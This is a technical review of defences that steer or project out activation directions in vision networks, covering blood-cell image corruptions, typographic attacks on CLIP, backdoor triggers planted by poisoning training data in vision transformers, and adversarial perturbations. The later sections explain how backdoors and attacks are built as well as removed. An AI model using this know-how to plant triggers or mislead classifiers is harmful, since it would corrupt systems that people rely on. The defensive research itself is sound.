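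Kirti and Zylberberg attribute the difference of seven points to the independence of the two splits. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because 1,712 validation images in 55 versions give over 94,000 differences, which should determine ten directions quite precisely. The caption of the plot with the 76.4% refers to recovery within and across corruptions. This suggests that the figure comes from a separate set of directions for each corruption, whereas the validation test used ten directions for all eleven. If so, much of the difference is the price of not knowing which corruption an image has. (Their appendix also mentions corruptions only on test images, which leaves it unclear how they made the corrupted validation set.)

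The validation test uses new cells but the same eleven corruptions at the same severities. Kirti and Zylberberg did not report results for a corruption left out of the calibration set.

The paper also does not report how the projection affects accuracy on clean images. The 97.43% is the penalised network's accuracy before projection. Any loss from the projection could well be small at k = 10, but a laboratory whose images are mostly clean would need to measure it, because even a small loss on those images could outweigh the gain on the few corrupted ones.

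### More directions, but less overlap

One might expect a network with better-separated noise to have simpler noise. The opposite happened. In the ordinary network, 11 directions captured 90% of the variance of the displacements, and in the penalised network 33 were necessary. (Both counts refer to the variance within the first 50 directions, not all 512.)

The overlap with the classes explains most of this. In the ordinary network, 61% of the squared displacement lies in at most eight dimensions, so a few directions must capture most of it. The penalty reduced this share to 16.3%. The remaining 83.7% lies in the other 504 or so dimensions, where the penalty does not stop it from spreading out. More directions are harder to estimate, but deleting them removes less of the information that distinguishes the cell types.

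The 16.3% is still about ten times what random directions would give. As a share, it could have fallen partly because the displacement outside the signal subspace grew, which would fit the modest gain of 3.1 points before projection.

Deleting the displaced noise recovered 8.4 points, so the readout was still responding to some of the deleted directions, although Kirti and Zylberberg describe the noise as something it can ignore. This is plausibly because the readout was trained on clean images. If clean images hardly vary along a direction, training does little to reduce the weights there, and those weights cause errors only when a corruption moves the activation that way.

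The best result used k = 10 directions, far fewer than the 33 that hold 90% of the variance. The first ten probably include most of the displacement that affects the scores, and removing later ones also removes increasing amounts of class information.

### The transfer matrix

To test transfer most directly, Kirti and Zylberberg estimated a separate subspace for each corruption, using all five severities. They removed each of the eleven subspaces from images with each corruption and arranged the accuracies in an 11×11 matrix. The diagonal cells show how well a correction works on its own corruption, such as the defocus directions on defocused images, and the other 110 cells show how well it works on a different corruption.

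They summarise the result as "largely corruption-specific", meaning that a subspace helps mainly against the corruption it came from. They published the matrix as a heat map and discuss no individual pairs, so their account does not establish which subspaces help or harm under which other corruptions. The comparison also somewhat favours the diagonal, because all the subspaces come from the test images. A diagonal entry uses directions fitted to the same displacements it removes, while the other entries use directions fitted to displacements of the same blood cells under another corruption.

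The most informative pairs of corruptions would be higher and lower brightness, and higher and lower contrast. If darkening an image moves the activation in roughly the opposite direction to brightening it, both displacements lie along the same line. Projection removal would then transfer between the two corruptions, because it deletes the component along that line regardless of sign. Subtracting a fixed vector computed for one corruption would instead double the error caused by the other.

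Corruption-specific directions also help explain why the penalised network needs so many directions. They limit what a shared correction can do, since ten directions are too few to give each of the eleven corruptions its own.

### Blur, noise and further training

Networks trained on corrupted images show a similar pattern. Gao and colleagues trained six vision transformers, one for each of three strengths of Gaussian blur and three of Gaussian noise, and tested them on 1,000 new images per corruption. Training on either blur or noise barely helped with the other, but did no harm. Stronger corruption in training gave larger gains on the same corruption, and accuracy on clean images barely changed.

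Blur and noise are nearly opposite, since blur removes fine detail and noise adds it. Gao and colleagues did not test transfer between more similar corruptions, such as two kinds of blur, so the result doesn't rule it out. With one-vector centring, a mean from one corruption did work on others in the same group.

Gao and colleagues also compared the networks' activations on clean and blurred versions of the same photographs. They used a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that represents an activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. The features of clean and blurred images were about as similar after training on blur as before. The network had apparently learned to classify blurred images without moving their activations back towards the clean ones, whereas steering relies on that movement.

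Di Salvo and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on corrupted blood-cell images and measured its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen cell of one class a higher score for that class than a randomly chosen cell of another. Training on all the corruptions raised AUC on corrupted cells by 2.1 points, from 97.8 to 99.9. When they left the tested family of corruptions (blur, for example) out of training, the gain was 0.4 points. Across all twelve medical collections in the benchmark, the average gain was 9.2 points with all the corruptions and 4.0 with the tested family left out, so transfer was much better elsewhere than on blood cells. AUC can stay high while accuracy drops, so these gains can't be compared in size with those from projection.

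Some trained corrections do work on corruptions not seen in training. *DARA* (2026) adds small trained modules to a network that recognises individual animals, and a router that chooses among them for each image. It outperformed standard fine-tuning on unseen corruptions in all four animal collections tested. The router may explain this, because a fixed subspace does not allow a different correction to be chosen for each image. *Family Matters* (2025) adapted networks to ten corruptions using partly masked images, then tested them on five new corruptions without further updates. Masking whole patches gave the lowest error on the new corruptions, but masking single pixels or fine detail reduced accuracy to near chance on all five.

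### Real scanners and unseen languages

Real equipment can also provide exact pairs. Hou and Huang (2026) used 480 tissue regions from 48 slides, each scanned on five devices, in *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models*. They measured the distance between an image's final activation and that of the same tissue on a reference scanner, and how much various corrections reduce it. The one-vector correction subtracts the scanner's average shift, or the average shift of the other scanners if the device is new. The subspace correction shrinks the activation's components along several directions estimated from pairs.

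| Network | Correction | Scanner in the calibration set | New scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prost40M | one vector | 39% | 15% |
| Prost40M | subspace | 29% | 21% |
| DistillPath | one vector | 21% | 10% |
| DistillPath | subspace | 21% | 16% |

On a new scanner, the single vector lost more than half its benefit, while the subspace kept at least 70%. This may be because scanners differ along the same few directions, such as colour and sharpness, but by different amounts. The eleven blood-cell corruptions are more varied, which could explain why their subspaces transferred less well.

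These figures are distances, and shortening a distance does not necessarily correct any answers. In the same study, a more elaborate correction also moved images from the reference scanner, which needed no correction. For Prost40M, it moved them by 3.6 units on average, compared with an uncorrected distance of 18.7 between scanners. A version that Hou and Huang designed to leave such images alone reduced this movement to 1.9 units but corrected slightly less elsewhere.

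*Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) measures predictions on blood-cell images from different scanners. Removing the three main directions that separate the scanners, then retraining the readout, raised the F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses, averaged over classes) by 0.063 on other scanners and did not lower it on the original scanner. The result might be worse with a frozen readout, which could not adjust to the missing directions. The overlap between class and scanner directions did not predict which networks' performance dropped most on other datasets, although the overlap ranged only from 0.03 to 0.16. Overlap may matter mainly when it is large, as in Kirti and Zylberberg's ordinary network.

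Speech researchers have long used the same operation, which they call nuisance attribute projection. In *Simple Language Normalization Wins*, Hosseini-Kivanani (2026) applied it to a network that decides whether two recordings come from the same speaker, even if the speaker switches language. The differences were between one speaker's average activations in two languages. Removing 30 of 256 directions worked best, lowering the error rate from 2.70% to 2.18%, while removing 50 was slightly worse.

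Those error rates come from the same recordings that supplied the directions. On new speakers in 38 languages absent from that set, the error rate fell from 8.92 to 8.40. The absolute reduction was the same as on the original recordings, but the relative reduction was only 6%, compared with 19%, because the starting error was much higher. On the original recordings, the projection also worsened a cost measure that assumes only one comparison in a hundred involves the same speaker, raising it from 0.64 to 0.73.

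## Misleading text written on images in CLIP

In a typographic attack, a word is written on a photograph, and some networks then label the photograph with that word instead of the object shown. Blur and noise hide an object's details, whereas the word usually leaves the object in plain view but gives the network something else to recognise. The attack can be carried out with a pen and a sticky note and, unlike a hidden trigger, doesn't require tampering with the training data.

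Steering may work better against text written on images than against blur or noise. On SigLIP, removing one direction recovered over 80% of the accuracy lost to a text watermark, a much larger share than for noise or blur. But the watermark was the same every time. An attacker can write any word, and each word draws the answer towards a different class, so a correction is of little use against such attacks unless it also works on words outside its calibration set.

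### How CLIP comes to recognise words

CLIP consists of an image network and a text network, which turn their inputs into vectors of the same length. The networks are trained together on images and captions from the web to produce similar vectors for an image and its own caption, with similarity measured by the cosine of the angle between them. To classify an image, a program puts each class name into a sentence such as "A photo of a tabby cat", computes the sentence's vector, and picks the class whose vector is most similar to the image's, so new classes need no further training.

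Captions often repeat words that are visible in the image, such as a brand name, so CLIP learns to recognise writing as well as objects. It can then place a photograph of a cat with the word "Goose" on it closer to "A photo of a goose" than to "A photo of a cat". Goh and colleagues demonstrated the effect in 2021 with handwritten labels on objects. *SCAM* (2025) is a large collection of such photographs, with a second version that lacks the misleading words. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of typographic attacks on household robots, reports that misleading text lowered accuracy by 26% on average across 99 models.

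*Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* (Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau, 2022) found that CLIP can match nonsense words in images with their spelling, which suggests that it processes letters separately from their meaning. The paper also presents learned projections of CLIP's vectors that either isolate its ability to recognise spelling or remove it. These projections act on the output of the image network, while most later methods act inside the network.

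### Tracing the word through the network

In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues first look for the connections in the image network that carry the word. They use OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, with a 12-layer vision transformer. Each layer contains several attention heads and an MLP. An attention head gives every token a weighted sum of information from all tokens, so it can move information from a patch to the CLS token. An MLP processes each token separately. All components add their outputs to the residual stream, so each is in effect connected to every later one.

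Their method, Vi-CD (Visual Circuit Discovery), tests the connections by activation patching. The paper's terms can mislead here. For this search, it calls the photograph with the word the "clean" input and the one without it the "corrupted" input, because the behaviour to be traced is the recognition of the word. In the sense of a defence it is the other way round, since the word is the corruption. The search has four steps:

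1. Run the network on a photograph with the word and on the same photograph without it, and store what each component adds to the residual stream.
2. In the run with the word, replace what travels along one connection with the stored value from the run without the word.
3. If the score of the target class hardly changes, leave the replacement in place. Otherwise undo it and keep the connection.
4. Go on to the next connection.

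The remaining connections form a circuit. This circuit should be enough to make CLIP answer with the word, even when every other connection carries values from the photograph without the word. Vi-CD is slow for large networks because it has to test each connection at least once. To reduce the number of connections, Żukowska and colleagues treat all attention heads in a layer as one receiver, but each head as a separate sender. Repeated searches for the same object class produced circuits that overlapped only partly, so each is one of several possible circuits. For the attack words, Żukowska and colleagues average their results over 20 circuits per word.

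### Removing the word's direction

The circuit determines where to steer. For the direction, Żukowska and colleagues use ten batches of 16 clean-corrupted pairs. They compute a separate vector v for each sending component and each of the 50 tokens (49 patches and the CLS token):

v = mean( h_text/|h_text| − h_clean/|h_clean| )

Dividing each activation by its length gives all photographs equal weight, so a few very long activations cannot dominate the average. While the network runs, the correction is

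c = (h·v) / (|v|² + ε)

h′ = h − α·ReLU(c)·v

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. With α = 1, the correction is projection removal, except that the ReLU leaves an activation unchanged if it points away from the direction in which written text moves it. The correction applies only along the connections in the circuit.

The one-sided rule can reduce the harm to clean inputs, though it doesn't always eliminate it. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the corruption's direction was u = (−0.6, 0.8). The clean point A at (2, 0) has a component of −1.2 along u, so the rule would not move it, while ordinary projection removal moved it to (1.28, 0.96). The clean point B at (−2, 0) has a component of +1.2, so both methods would move it.

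### Results for three placements of text

The attack words are names of ImageNet classes. Their attack success, the share of images that CLIP labels with the written word, varies greatly. When many small copies of the word covered the photograph, attack success was 84.3% for "orange" and 0% for "projectile". Żukowska and colleagues selected 13 effective words and tried three placements: one large word, many small ones, and text along the border. They report results at the strength α that reduces attack success by 90%.

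| | Large text | Many small words | Border text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 39.1% → 2.8% | 39.4% → 1.6% | 39.5% → 3.1% |
| Accuracy on attacked images | 34.7% → 50.0% | 34.7% → 49.1% | 34.4% → 45.0% |
| Accuracy on clean images | 57.0% → 55.8% | 57.1% → 55.7% | 57.1% → 49.9% |

For large text, steering recovered about 69% of the lost accuracy and lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.2 points. It recovered 64% for small words and 47% for border text, where accuracy on clean images fell by 7.2 points. These results are far better than those for noise and blur in photographs. Accuracy rose by much less than attack success fell, partly because CLIP misclassifies 43% of the clean images. Many images that it no longer labels with the written word would have been misclassified even without the attack.

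Żukowska and colleagues suggest that steering against border text lowers accuracy on clean images more because border text is more intrusive, but there may be another reason. Without steering, the three placements have almost identical attack success rates in the table, but they differ widely in the paper's separate test of each word. In that test, averaged over twelve of the attack words, border text succeeded on 67% of images, many small words on 61% and one large word on 39%. The unsteered rates in the steering experiment closely match the large-text rates for each word. Perhaps all the test images in the steering experiment showed one large word, and only the calibration images differed in placement. The border column would then measure how well steering calibrated on border text works against large text, and how much correcting border text itself lowers accuracy on clean images would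 be unknown.

### Controls and unseen words

Żukowska and colleagues also jointly varied α and the last layer that the corrected connections could reach. Correcting only connections into early layers substantially reduced attack success while preserving most of the accuracy. These corrections reach the patches before later layers gather the patches' content into the CLS token.

The same procedure on an equal number of random connections reduced attack success much less. Strong steering up to the middle layers increased attack success when the random connections came from outside the circuit. The choice of connections therefore matters. The control does not test the choice of direction, because the directions for the random connections were estimated in the same way. Steering the circuit's own connections with random vectors of equal length would test this, but the paper reports no such comparison.

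A second experiment shows why random controls are necessary. On the RoCOCO benchmark, CLIP has to find the right caption for an image, and some of the wrong captions contain added words for weapons. Żukowska and colleagues removed directions for rifles and revolvers from the image network, and the rate at which CLIP chose manipulated captions fell from 11.7% to about 5%. Using random connections instead lowered the rate to about 9%, so roughly 40% of the improvement did not depend on finding the right circuit. The experiment also leaves open whether the steered network still recognises photographs of rifles.

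The averaging method mattered less. They also tried the medoid instead of the mean, which is the difference vector with the highest total cosine similarity to the others, and tried subtracting the activations before dividing by the length. All the variants worked, but dividing first gave the best results, and they used it with the mean in the main experiments.

A more serious limitation is that the circuits were estimated separately for each attack word and not tested on words left out of the estimation. The results therefore show only that steering can remove the effect of a word the defender expects, such as "orange". An attacker who can choose among thousands of words has no reason to pick one of the thirteen studied. Each vector is also specific to one position in the image, so it may work less well on text placed elsewhere.

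### Dyslexify: switching off attention heads

A defence can avoid choosing a direction by switching off the components that transmit information about written text. *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) first trained linear probes on the CLS token at every layer, some to identify the object and others to identify the written word. Accuracy for the object rose gradually through the network. Accuracy for the word was low in the early layers, rose steeply in the second half and exceeded 99% at the end. Attention layers produced the increases, while MLPs tended to reduce accuracy.

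They then added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each head's attention from the CLS token to the patches fell on the text. A few heads in the second half of the network scored noticeably higher than the rest. Dyslexify goes through the heads in order of this score and switches off each one that improves accuracy on attacked images when switched off. It stops when accuracy on clean images would fall by one percentage point, or after too many heads in a row bring no improvement. Switching off a head sets its contribution to the CLS token to zero and leaves the patches unchanged.

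Across five sizes of OpenCLIP, the method removed between 4.5% and 10.1% of the heads. In the smallest network, ViT-B, it removed 8 of 144. This raised ViT-B's accuracy on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, from 46.9% to 66.8% on photographs with an added word and from 74.4% to 75.0% on clean photographs. The larger networks gained between 17 and 22 percentage points on photographs with an added word and lost less than one point on clean ones.

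Hufe and colleagues also tested transfer by selecting the heads using digital text and then evaluating the networks on three collections, mostly of objects with sticky notes: RTA-100, PAINT, and a set from Materzyńska and colleagues. Accuracy increased by 9 to 31 points, depending on the network and collection, without anyone needing to know the words in advance.

The method also worked in a medical network for skin lesions. On one collection of melanoma images, misleading text reduced accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%. Dyslexify raised it to 81.4%, recovering about 88% of the loss without reducing accuracy on clean images. On two other collections, it recovered only about 31% and 55% of the loss.

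Hufe and colleagues also tested a simpler defence, which ran a text detector on each image and blurred the regions it found. It outperformed Dyslexify. On ImageNet-100 with added words, accuracy rose to 68.5% in ViT-B, against 66.8% for Dyslexify. In ViT-G, one of the larger networks, it rose from 46.7% to 79.6%, against 68.8%. Accuracy on clean images stayed within 0.3 percentage points of its original value. The detector has to run on every image, whereas switching off heads adds no computation once the search is complete. They report the comparison only for digital text, which is probably easier to detect than handwriting. Even so, any method that works on activations should be compared with this baseline, which Żukowska and colleagues did not include.

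### Suppressing features of a sparse autoencoder

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, keep the idea of removing directions but use hundreds of them. Their sparse autoencoder writes an activation as

h = Σ fⱼnⱼ + b + error

where each nⱼ is a direction of length one, fⱼ is the strength of that feature in the current activation, and b is a constant vector. The dictionary has 49,152 features for activations with 768 entries.

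To find the features for writing, they compared feature strengths in the last layer for ImageNet-100 photographs with and without an added word. They selected each feature whose average strength rose by more than 1 when the word was present. They then added features whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.2 with that of a feature already selected, which brought the total to 495, or about 1% of the dictionary. The defence sets the strengths of these features to zero.

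This method resembles one-sided projection removal along many directions, each of which has an effect only when its feature is active. Different features can respond to different words, so the method does not have to represent all writing by one average. Accuracy rose from 66% to 72% on RTA-100, from 63% to 67% on PAINT and from 54% to 79% on the Materzyńska set. Accuracy on clean ImageNet images fell by 0.7 points.

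Defense-Prefix, which trains an extra token for the text network, scored 73%, 66% and 83% on the same three sets. It does not change the image network, so Joseph and colleagues could combine the two methods. The combination reached 88% on the Materzyńska set but added little on the others.

### Finding the text heads without labels

Dyslexify needs labelled images because it checks accuracy after each head. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) reduce this requirement in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*. They train a sparse autoencoder variant on the last fifth of the network's layers, with a separate set of features for each attention head, and score the heads in one of two ways.

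The first, the Clarity Score, is the average similarity between the CLIP vectors of the images that activate a feature most. A feature for writing scores lower than one for ducks because it responds to book covers, watermarks and shop signs, which have little in common except text. The method suppresses heads whose average score is more than one standard deviation below the mean for their layer. It doesn't need class labels or images with added text.

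The second is the Text Attribution Score. Liu and colleagues add a strip of text to the edge of unlabelled images and compute how much attention to each patch would strengthen a feature. The score is high when text patches contribute more than the rest of the image. Choosing its threshold requires a small set of attacked images.

In the selected heads, all attention from the CLS token to the patches moves to the CLS token itself, so the heads can no longer pass on what the patches contain. An optional gate makes this conditional. On clean images, Liu and colleagues measure the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the length φ of each head's contribution to the CLS token. At run time, they suppress the head only if

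(φ − μ)/σ > θ

They choose the threshold θ for each network using a set of attacked images, so the gated version is no longer entirely label-free. The accuracies below are averages over five sizes of OpenCLIP.

| Method | Clean ImageNet-100 | RTA-100 | Materzyńska set | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% |
| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% |
| Clarity Score | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% |
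| Clarity Score with gate | 81.4% | 67.7% | 76.8% | 68.4% |
| Text Attribution Score | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% |
| Text Attribution Score with gate | 81.2% | 69.4% | 73.0% | 70.5% |

The gate gives up some accuracy on attacked images to preserve more accuracy on clean ones. It helped most in the largest network, where suppression by Clarity Score lowered accuracy on clean images by 3.3 points without the gate and 0.4 with it. The advantage over Dyslexify is less certain than it appears in the table. Using more data, Hufe and colleagues had reported averages of 68.5%, 70.7% and 72.2% on the three attacked sets, and the last is higher than any result from the new method. But PAINT has only 110 images, so differences of one or two points there mean little.

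Liu and colleagues compared selecting heads by Clarity Score with 20 random selections of the same number of heads in each network. On average, random selections changed accuracy on attacked images by between −5.1 and +7.9 points and reduced clean accuracy by 4 to 12 points. Selecting by Clarity Score did better than even the best random selection in every network, though by only 0.2 points in the largest.

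A defender who can add text to images may not need the trained features. On ViT-B, a ranking of heads computed directly from the network's gradients agreed slightly better with the heads' measured effects than the Text Attribution Score did. The same group's earlier paper, *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026), located text heads using random directions instead of trained features.

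### Why heads transfer better than one direction

Liu and colleagues also tried a method closer to ordinary steering. For each head, they computed one average direction for text and used it to find and suppress text patches. This did not restore accuracy on attacked images. The average direction detected text patches with an AUC between 0.37 and 0.65, where 0.5 is chance, while individual features reached 0.74 to 0.92. They attribute this gap to many features responding to particular words and cancelling out when averaged.

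The heads themselves are much less selective about which text they respond to. When Liu and colleagues replaced real words with scrambled letters, the ranking of heads by Text Attribution Score stayed almost the same in ViT-B (a rank correlation of 0.98) and similar in the larger ViT-H (0.79). Switching off a head can therefore block words that weren't used to select it, which would explain the good results on sticky notes. This result also makes it more worrying that Żukowska and colleagues didn't test their directions on unseen words. Those directions might contain a part common to all writing, but they could equally depend on the chosen word.

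The advantage of heads is smaller in vision-language models, where a language model answers questions using the image network's output. Dyslexify protects only the CLS token, but many of these models also use the patch tokens, or use only those. Liu and colleagues therefore set the whole output of the selected heads to zero. In Gemma-3 12B, this raised accuracy on the easiest attacked questions from 49.9% to 52.3%, but zeroing random heads worked equally well on these questions and on those of medium difficulty. In InternVL3.5, zeroing the selected heads had no clear effect.

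### The cost when the text matters

A small loss on ImageNet is weak evidence that a defence is harmless, because recognising an object rarely requires reading. Hufe and colleagues tested reading directly by showing CLIP photographs of single words and having it choose the right word from a short list. Dyslexify lowered accuracy from 55.5% to 25.0% in ViT-B, from 65.8% to 35.5% in ViT-L, and by 12 to 20 points in the three larger networks. Hufe and colleagues therefore advise against using networks modified with Dyslexify for any application that benefits from text recognition.

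The other groups report no such test. Liu and colleagues expect their method to impair reading but leave the measurement to future work, and Joseph and colleagues give only the loss on ImageNet. Vi-CD's steering might do narrower damage, since it targets one word at a time. But CLIP has to place the written word "orange" near pictures of oranges, so removing the word's direction could make the fruit harder to recognise. Average accuracy would hardly show this, because ImageNet has 1,000 classes and losing one completely would lower the average by only 0.1 points.

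A gate like the one above does not solve the problem, because it responds to both misleading and useful writing. The word "poison" is a corruption when it is on a sticky note attached to an apple and the task is to identify the fruit, but on a bottle it may be the most important thing in the picture. Steering and head suppression leave the weights unchanged, so an operator can switch them off for tasks that involve reading, but this requires a way to determine which tasks those are.

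*Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes an image network that takes this information as a written instruction. The network becomes more robust to typographic attacks when instructed to ignore the text, and a different instruction makes it represent the text instead of the object. Vision-language models can also combine robustness with the ability to read. *SCAM* found that those with larger language models were less susceptible to the attack and better at understanding the text.

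## Backdoor triggers and adversarial perturbations in images

Backdoor triggers and adversarial perturbations can change an image in ways that people hardly notice, unlike a sticky note with a misleading word on it. A trigger works only if the attacker has tampered with the training data, whereas an attacker can compute a perturbation for a network that has already been trained, without any tampering.

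Steering should work better against backdoor triggers than against adversarial perturbations. The same trigger is used in many images, so it may shift their activations in much the same way, whereas each perturbation is specific to its image.

### Adding and subtracting a trigger

To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds a trigger, such as a small patch or a slight distortion, to a small share of the training images and changes their labels to a target class. The trained network classifies ordinary images normally but assigns triggered ones to the target class. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) studies such backdoors in 12-layer vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, with triggers in 1%, 5% or 10% of the training images.

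They computed the corruption direction v at each layer from pairs of images with and without the trigger. One version of v contains only the shift of the CLS token, and the other contains a separate shift for every token. They then added v to the activations of clean images and subtracted it from those of triggered images. If v represents the trigger, adding it should produce the target class, and subtracting it should bring back the original answers.

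The averages cover 33 networks in which the attack worked at least 90% of the time. Without steering, these networks classified 82.8% of clean images correctly but only 2.1% of triggered ones. Adding the all-token vector at one layer sent 93.7% of clean images to the target class. Subtracting it raised accuracy on triggered images to 53.8%, recovering about 64% of the accuracy lost to the trigger. The CLS vector was much weaker. Adding it sent 67.6% of clean images to the target class, and subtracting it raised accuracy on triggered images to only 21.3%. Karayalçin and colleagues did not tune the steering strength. For each network, they used the layer where the combined effect of adding and subtracting increased most from the previous layer, which may not be the best layer for a defence.

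The best layer depends on the trigger. With fixed patterns, such as a patch or a faint picture blended over the whole image, the all-token vector worked best in the earliest layers, where different image patches contain different parts of the pattern and the network has not yet combined them. Triggers that vary from image to image were harder to reproduce, and a fixed vector in the early layers could not match these triggers' usual success rate.

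The CLS vector had almost no effect in the earliest layers, then became effective within two or three layers. For SSBA, an invisible pattern that differs between images, this happened around layer 5 or 6 on all three datasets. Such subtle triggers reached the CLS token earlier than fixed patterns, probably because each patch contains enough of the distortion to detect it separately. Correcting the CLS token before the trigger reaches it removes nothing, and correcting it afterwards may leave the trigger in other tokens. Subtraction in the last layers can also seem more effective than it is, because it may only stop the network from ever choosing the target class.

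### Removing the direction from the weights

Karayalçin and colleagues also edited the networks so that no component could write along the trigger's direction. With u as the direction scaled to length one, they replaced each weight matrix W that writes to the residual stream by

W′ = W − uuᵀW

This covers the embedding layer and the output matrices of all attention layers and MLPs. Average attack success fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, and accuracy on triggered images rose to 64.7%, a recovery of about 78%. Clean accuracy fell by 0.8 points, to 82.0%. Subtraction was applied only to triggered images, so its effect on clean accuracy is unknown.

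The edit probably works better because it in effect projects the signal out completely at every layer and token. After subtraction at one layer, later layers can produce the signal again from what remains of the trigger. Applying the same projection to the activations at runtime should have nearly the same effect as the edit, so the comparison is little evidence about whether changing weights is better than changing activations.

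Results for individual triggers on CIFAR-100, with 5% of the training images poisoned, show where the edit fell short. The last column appears to give the share of clean target-class images that the network still recognised.

| Trigger | Attack success | Accuracy on triggered images | Clean accuracy | Target class recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet (patch) | 78.7% → 0.0% | 18.7% → 80.7% | 81.5% → 81.8% | 91% → 70% |
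| TrojanNN (patch) | 99.7% → 0.0% | 0.3% → 55.7% | 83.1% → 81.6% | 90% → 0% |
| Blended (faint picture) | 99.5% → 53.9% | 0.5% → 22.8% | 82.5% → 81.9% | 92% → 81% |
| WaNet (slight warping) | 75.8% → 0.0% | 18.8% → 69.8% | 71.4% → 70.9% | 75% → 14% |
| SSBA (invisible pattern) | 98.0% → 0.1% | 1.7% → 73.6% | 82.3% → 82.8% | 89% → 74% |
| BPP (fewer colours) | 98.2% → 0.0% | 1.5% → 64.0% | 71.9% → 71.7% | 73% → 38% |

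The edit brought the success rate of every attack below 5% except Blended on CIFAR-100. With TrojanNN, the edited network no longer recognised any genuine images of the target class, but this hardly affects the average accuracy over 100 classes. The direction evidently contains the trigger and also part of what the network uses to identify the target class. An attack success rate of zero is less impressive if the network has stopped predicting the target class altogether, although it did assign more than half of the triggered images to their original classes.

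All of this requires knowing the trigger, and Karayalçin and colleagues do not present it as a practical defence. They also tried to detect backdoors from the weights alone, by checking whether the early layers write unusually strongly along one class's readout vector. This method easily detected WaNet and BPP, was borderline for SSBA, and failed for patch triggers such as TrojanNN. A successful detection identifies only the target class, so an engineer would still have to reconstruct the trigger to make clean-corrupted pairs.

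### Perturbations that use a backdoor

Karayalçin and colleagues also attacked the same networks with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method that perturbs clean images in repeated small steps to increase the network's error while keeping every pixel close to its original value. In the BPP network from the table, 999 of 3,200 perturbed images ended up in the target class. In the last layer measured, the displacements of these images had an average cosine of 0.87 with the trigger's direction, against 0.16 for the other images. In the BadNet network the averages were only 0.27 and 0.02, so small pixel changes can evidently imitate a subtle trigger but not a visible patch.

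Activation steering that corrects a subtle backdoor might also remove some adversarial perturbations, though nobody has tested this. A network without a backdoor has no ready-made steering direction, so a defender has to estimate one for each attacked image.

### A direction from the attacked image itself

A perturbation is delicate. Cropping, blurring or compressing the image partly destroys it, and the activation then moves some of the way back. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer*, use this movement to estimate the direction in CLIP. Their method, directional bias-guided defence (DBD), has four steps:

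1. Make 31 altered copies of the image by cropping, compression, added noise, blurring and similar operations. Compute their final activations and keep the 16 with the most confident predictions.
2. Average their displacements from the original activation h to obtain d = mean(hᵢ − h).
3. Compute the average cosine between the individual displacements and d. Copies of a clean image scatter in different directions, while copies of an attacked one move together.
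4. If this score is above 0.8, use h + 2.5d for classification. Otherwise use h + d, the plain average of the copies.

The vector −d thus serves as the corruption direction. In CLIP's ViT-B/16, d had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 with the true path back to the clean activation. The factor of 2.5 is necessary because the copies cover only part of that path. Over 15 datasets and three attack settings, the plain average of the copies gave 34.8% accuracy on attacked images, and the longer shift gave 92.1%. When Liu and colleagues applied the longer shift to every image, clean accuracy fell from 60.6% to 58.9%. The gate in step 4 brought clean accuracy back to 61.2% and reduced accuracy on attacked images by only 0.4 points.

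On ten collections of images, such as cars, pets and textures, DBD raised ViT-B/16's accuracy under attack from 0% to 93.8%. This is far above the undefended network's 67.9% on clean images because the attack uses the correct label to push each image away from its true class. Reversing the push therefore points towards the right answer, even if CLIP would have misclassified the clean image. On five of the collections, DBD correctly classified between 85% and 96% of the attacked images that CLIP would have misclassified when clean.

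Liu and colleagues removed this advantage by attacking CLIP's own predictions instead of the true labels. Across six datasets, accuracy under this attack was 2.9% without a defence and 66.8% with DBD, which is still about 99% of the 67.5% accuracy on clean images. The attacker knew about CLIP but not DBD, and DBD is much weaker against an attacker who knows about both.

On clean satellite photographs, ViT-B/16's accuracy fell from 55.7% to 44.9%, a larger drop than the average for clean images. Liu and colleagues also had to change the settings for other attacks, lowering the gate's threshold to 0.6 and, for the FGSM attack, doubling the shift. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect could not make these adjustments.

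### Searching a small subspace

Jang, Seo and colleagues (*T-VSS*, 2026) measured how uniformly a perturbation shifts activations across versions of the same image. They made 64 versions of each ImageNet validation photograph, with and without the attack, and compared the matching activations. The average shift accounted for 43.5% of the squared displacement in ViT-B/16 and 23.0% in CLIP's ResNet-50. In the notation of the first section, |v|² is less than half of mean |dᵢ|² even when all the pairs come from the same photograph. A single vector for different photographs, each with its own perturbation, would presumably account for a smaller share.

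Test-time visual subspace steering (T-VSS) therefore searches for a correction within a subspace instead of using the average movement of the copies. It applies SVD to the differences between 63 altered copies and the original, and keeps enough directions to capture 90% of their squared length. This takes about two directions for attacked images in ViT-B/16 and 13 for clean ones. T-VSS then uses one step of gradient descent to look for a shift within that subspace that makes the predictions for all versions more confident. It adds this shift to every version and averages the resulting predictions, giving more weight to versions whose activations resemble those of their neighbours. T-VSS has no gate, so clean images go through the same procedure.

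On eight datasets, T-VSS raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 45.8% in ViT-B/16 and from 0.4% to 48.5% in ResNet-50, while accuracy on clean images fell by one point in each. Most of the gain came from averaging the altered copies, which alone gave 38.4% and 44.6%, and steering added the remaining 7.4 and 3.9 points. Steering in a random subspace with the same number of directions gave only 38.2% and 44.0%, so the benefit of steering comes entirely from the choice of directions.

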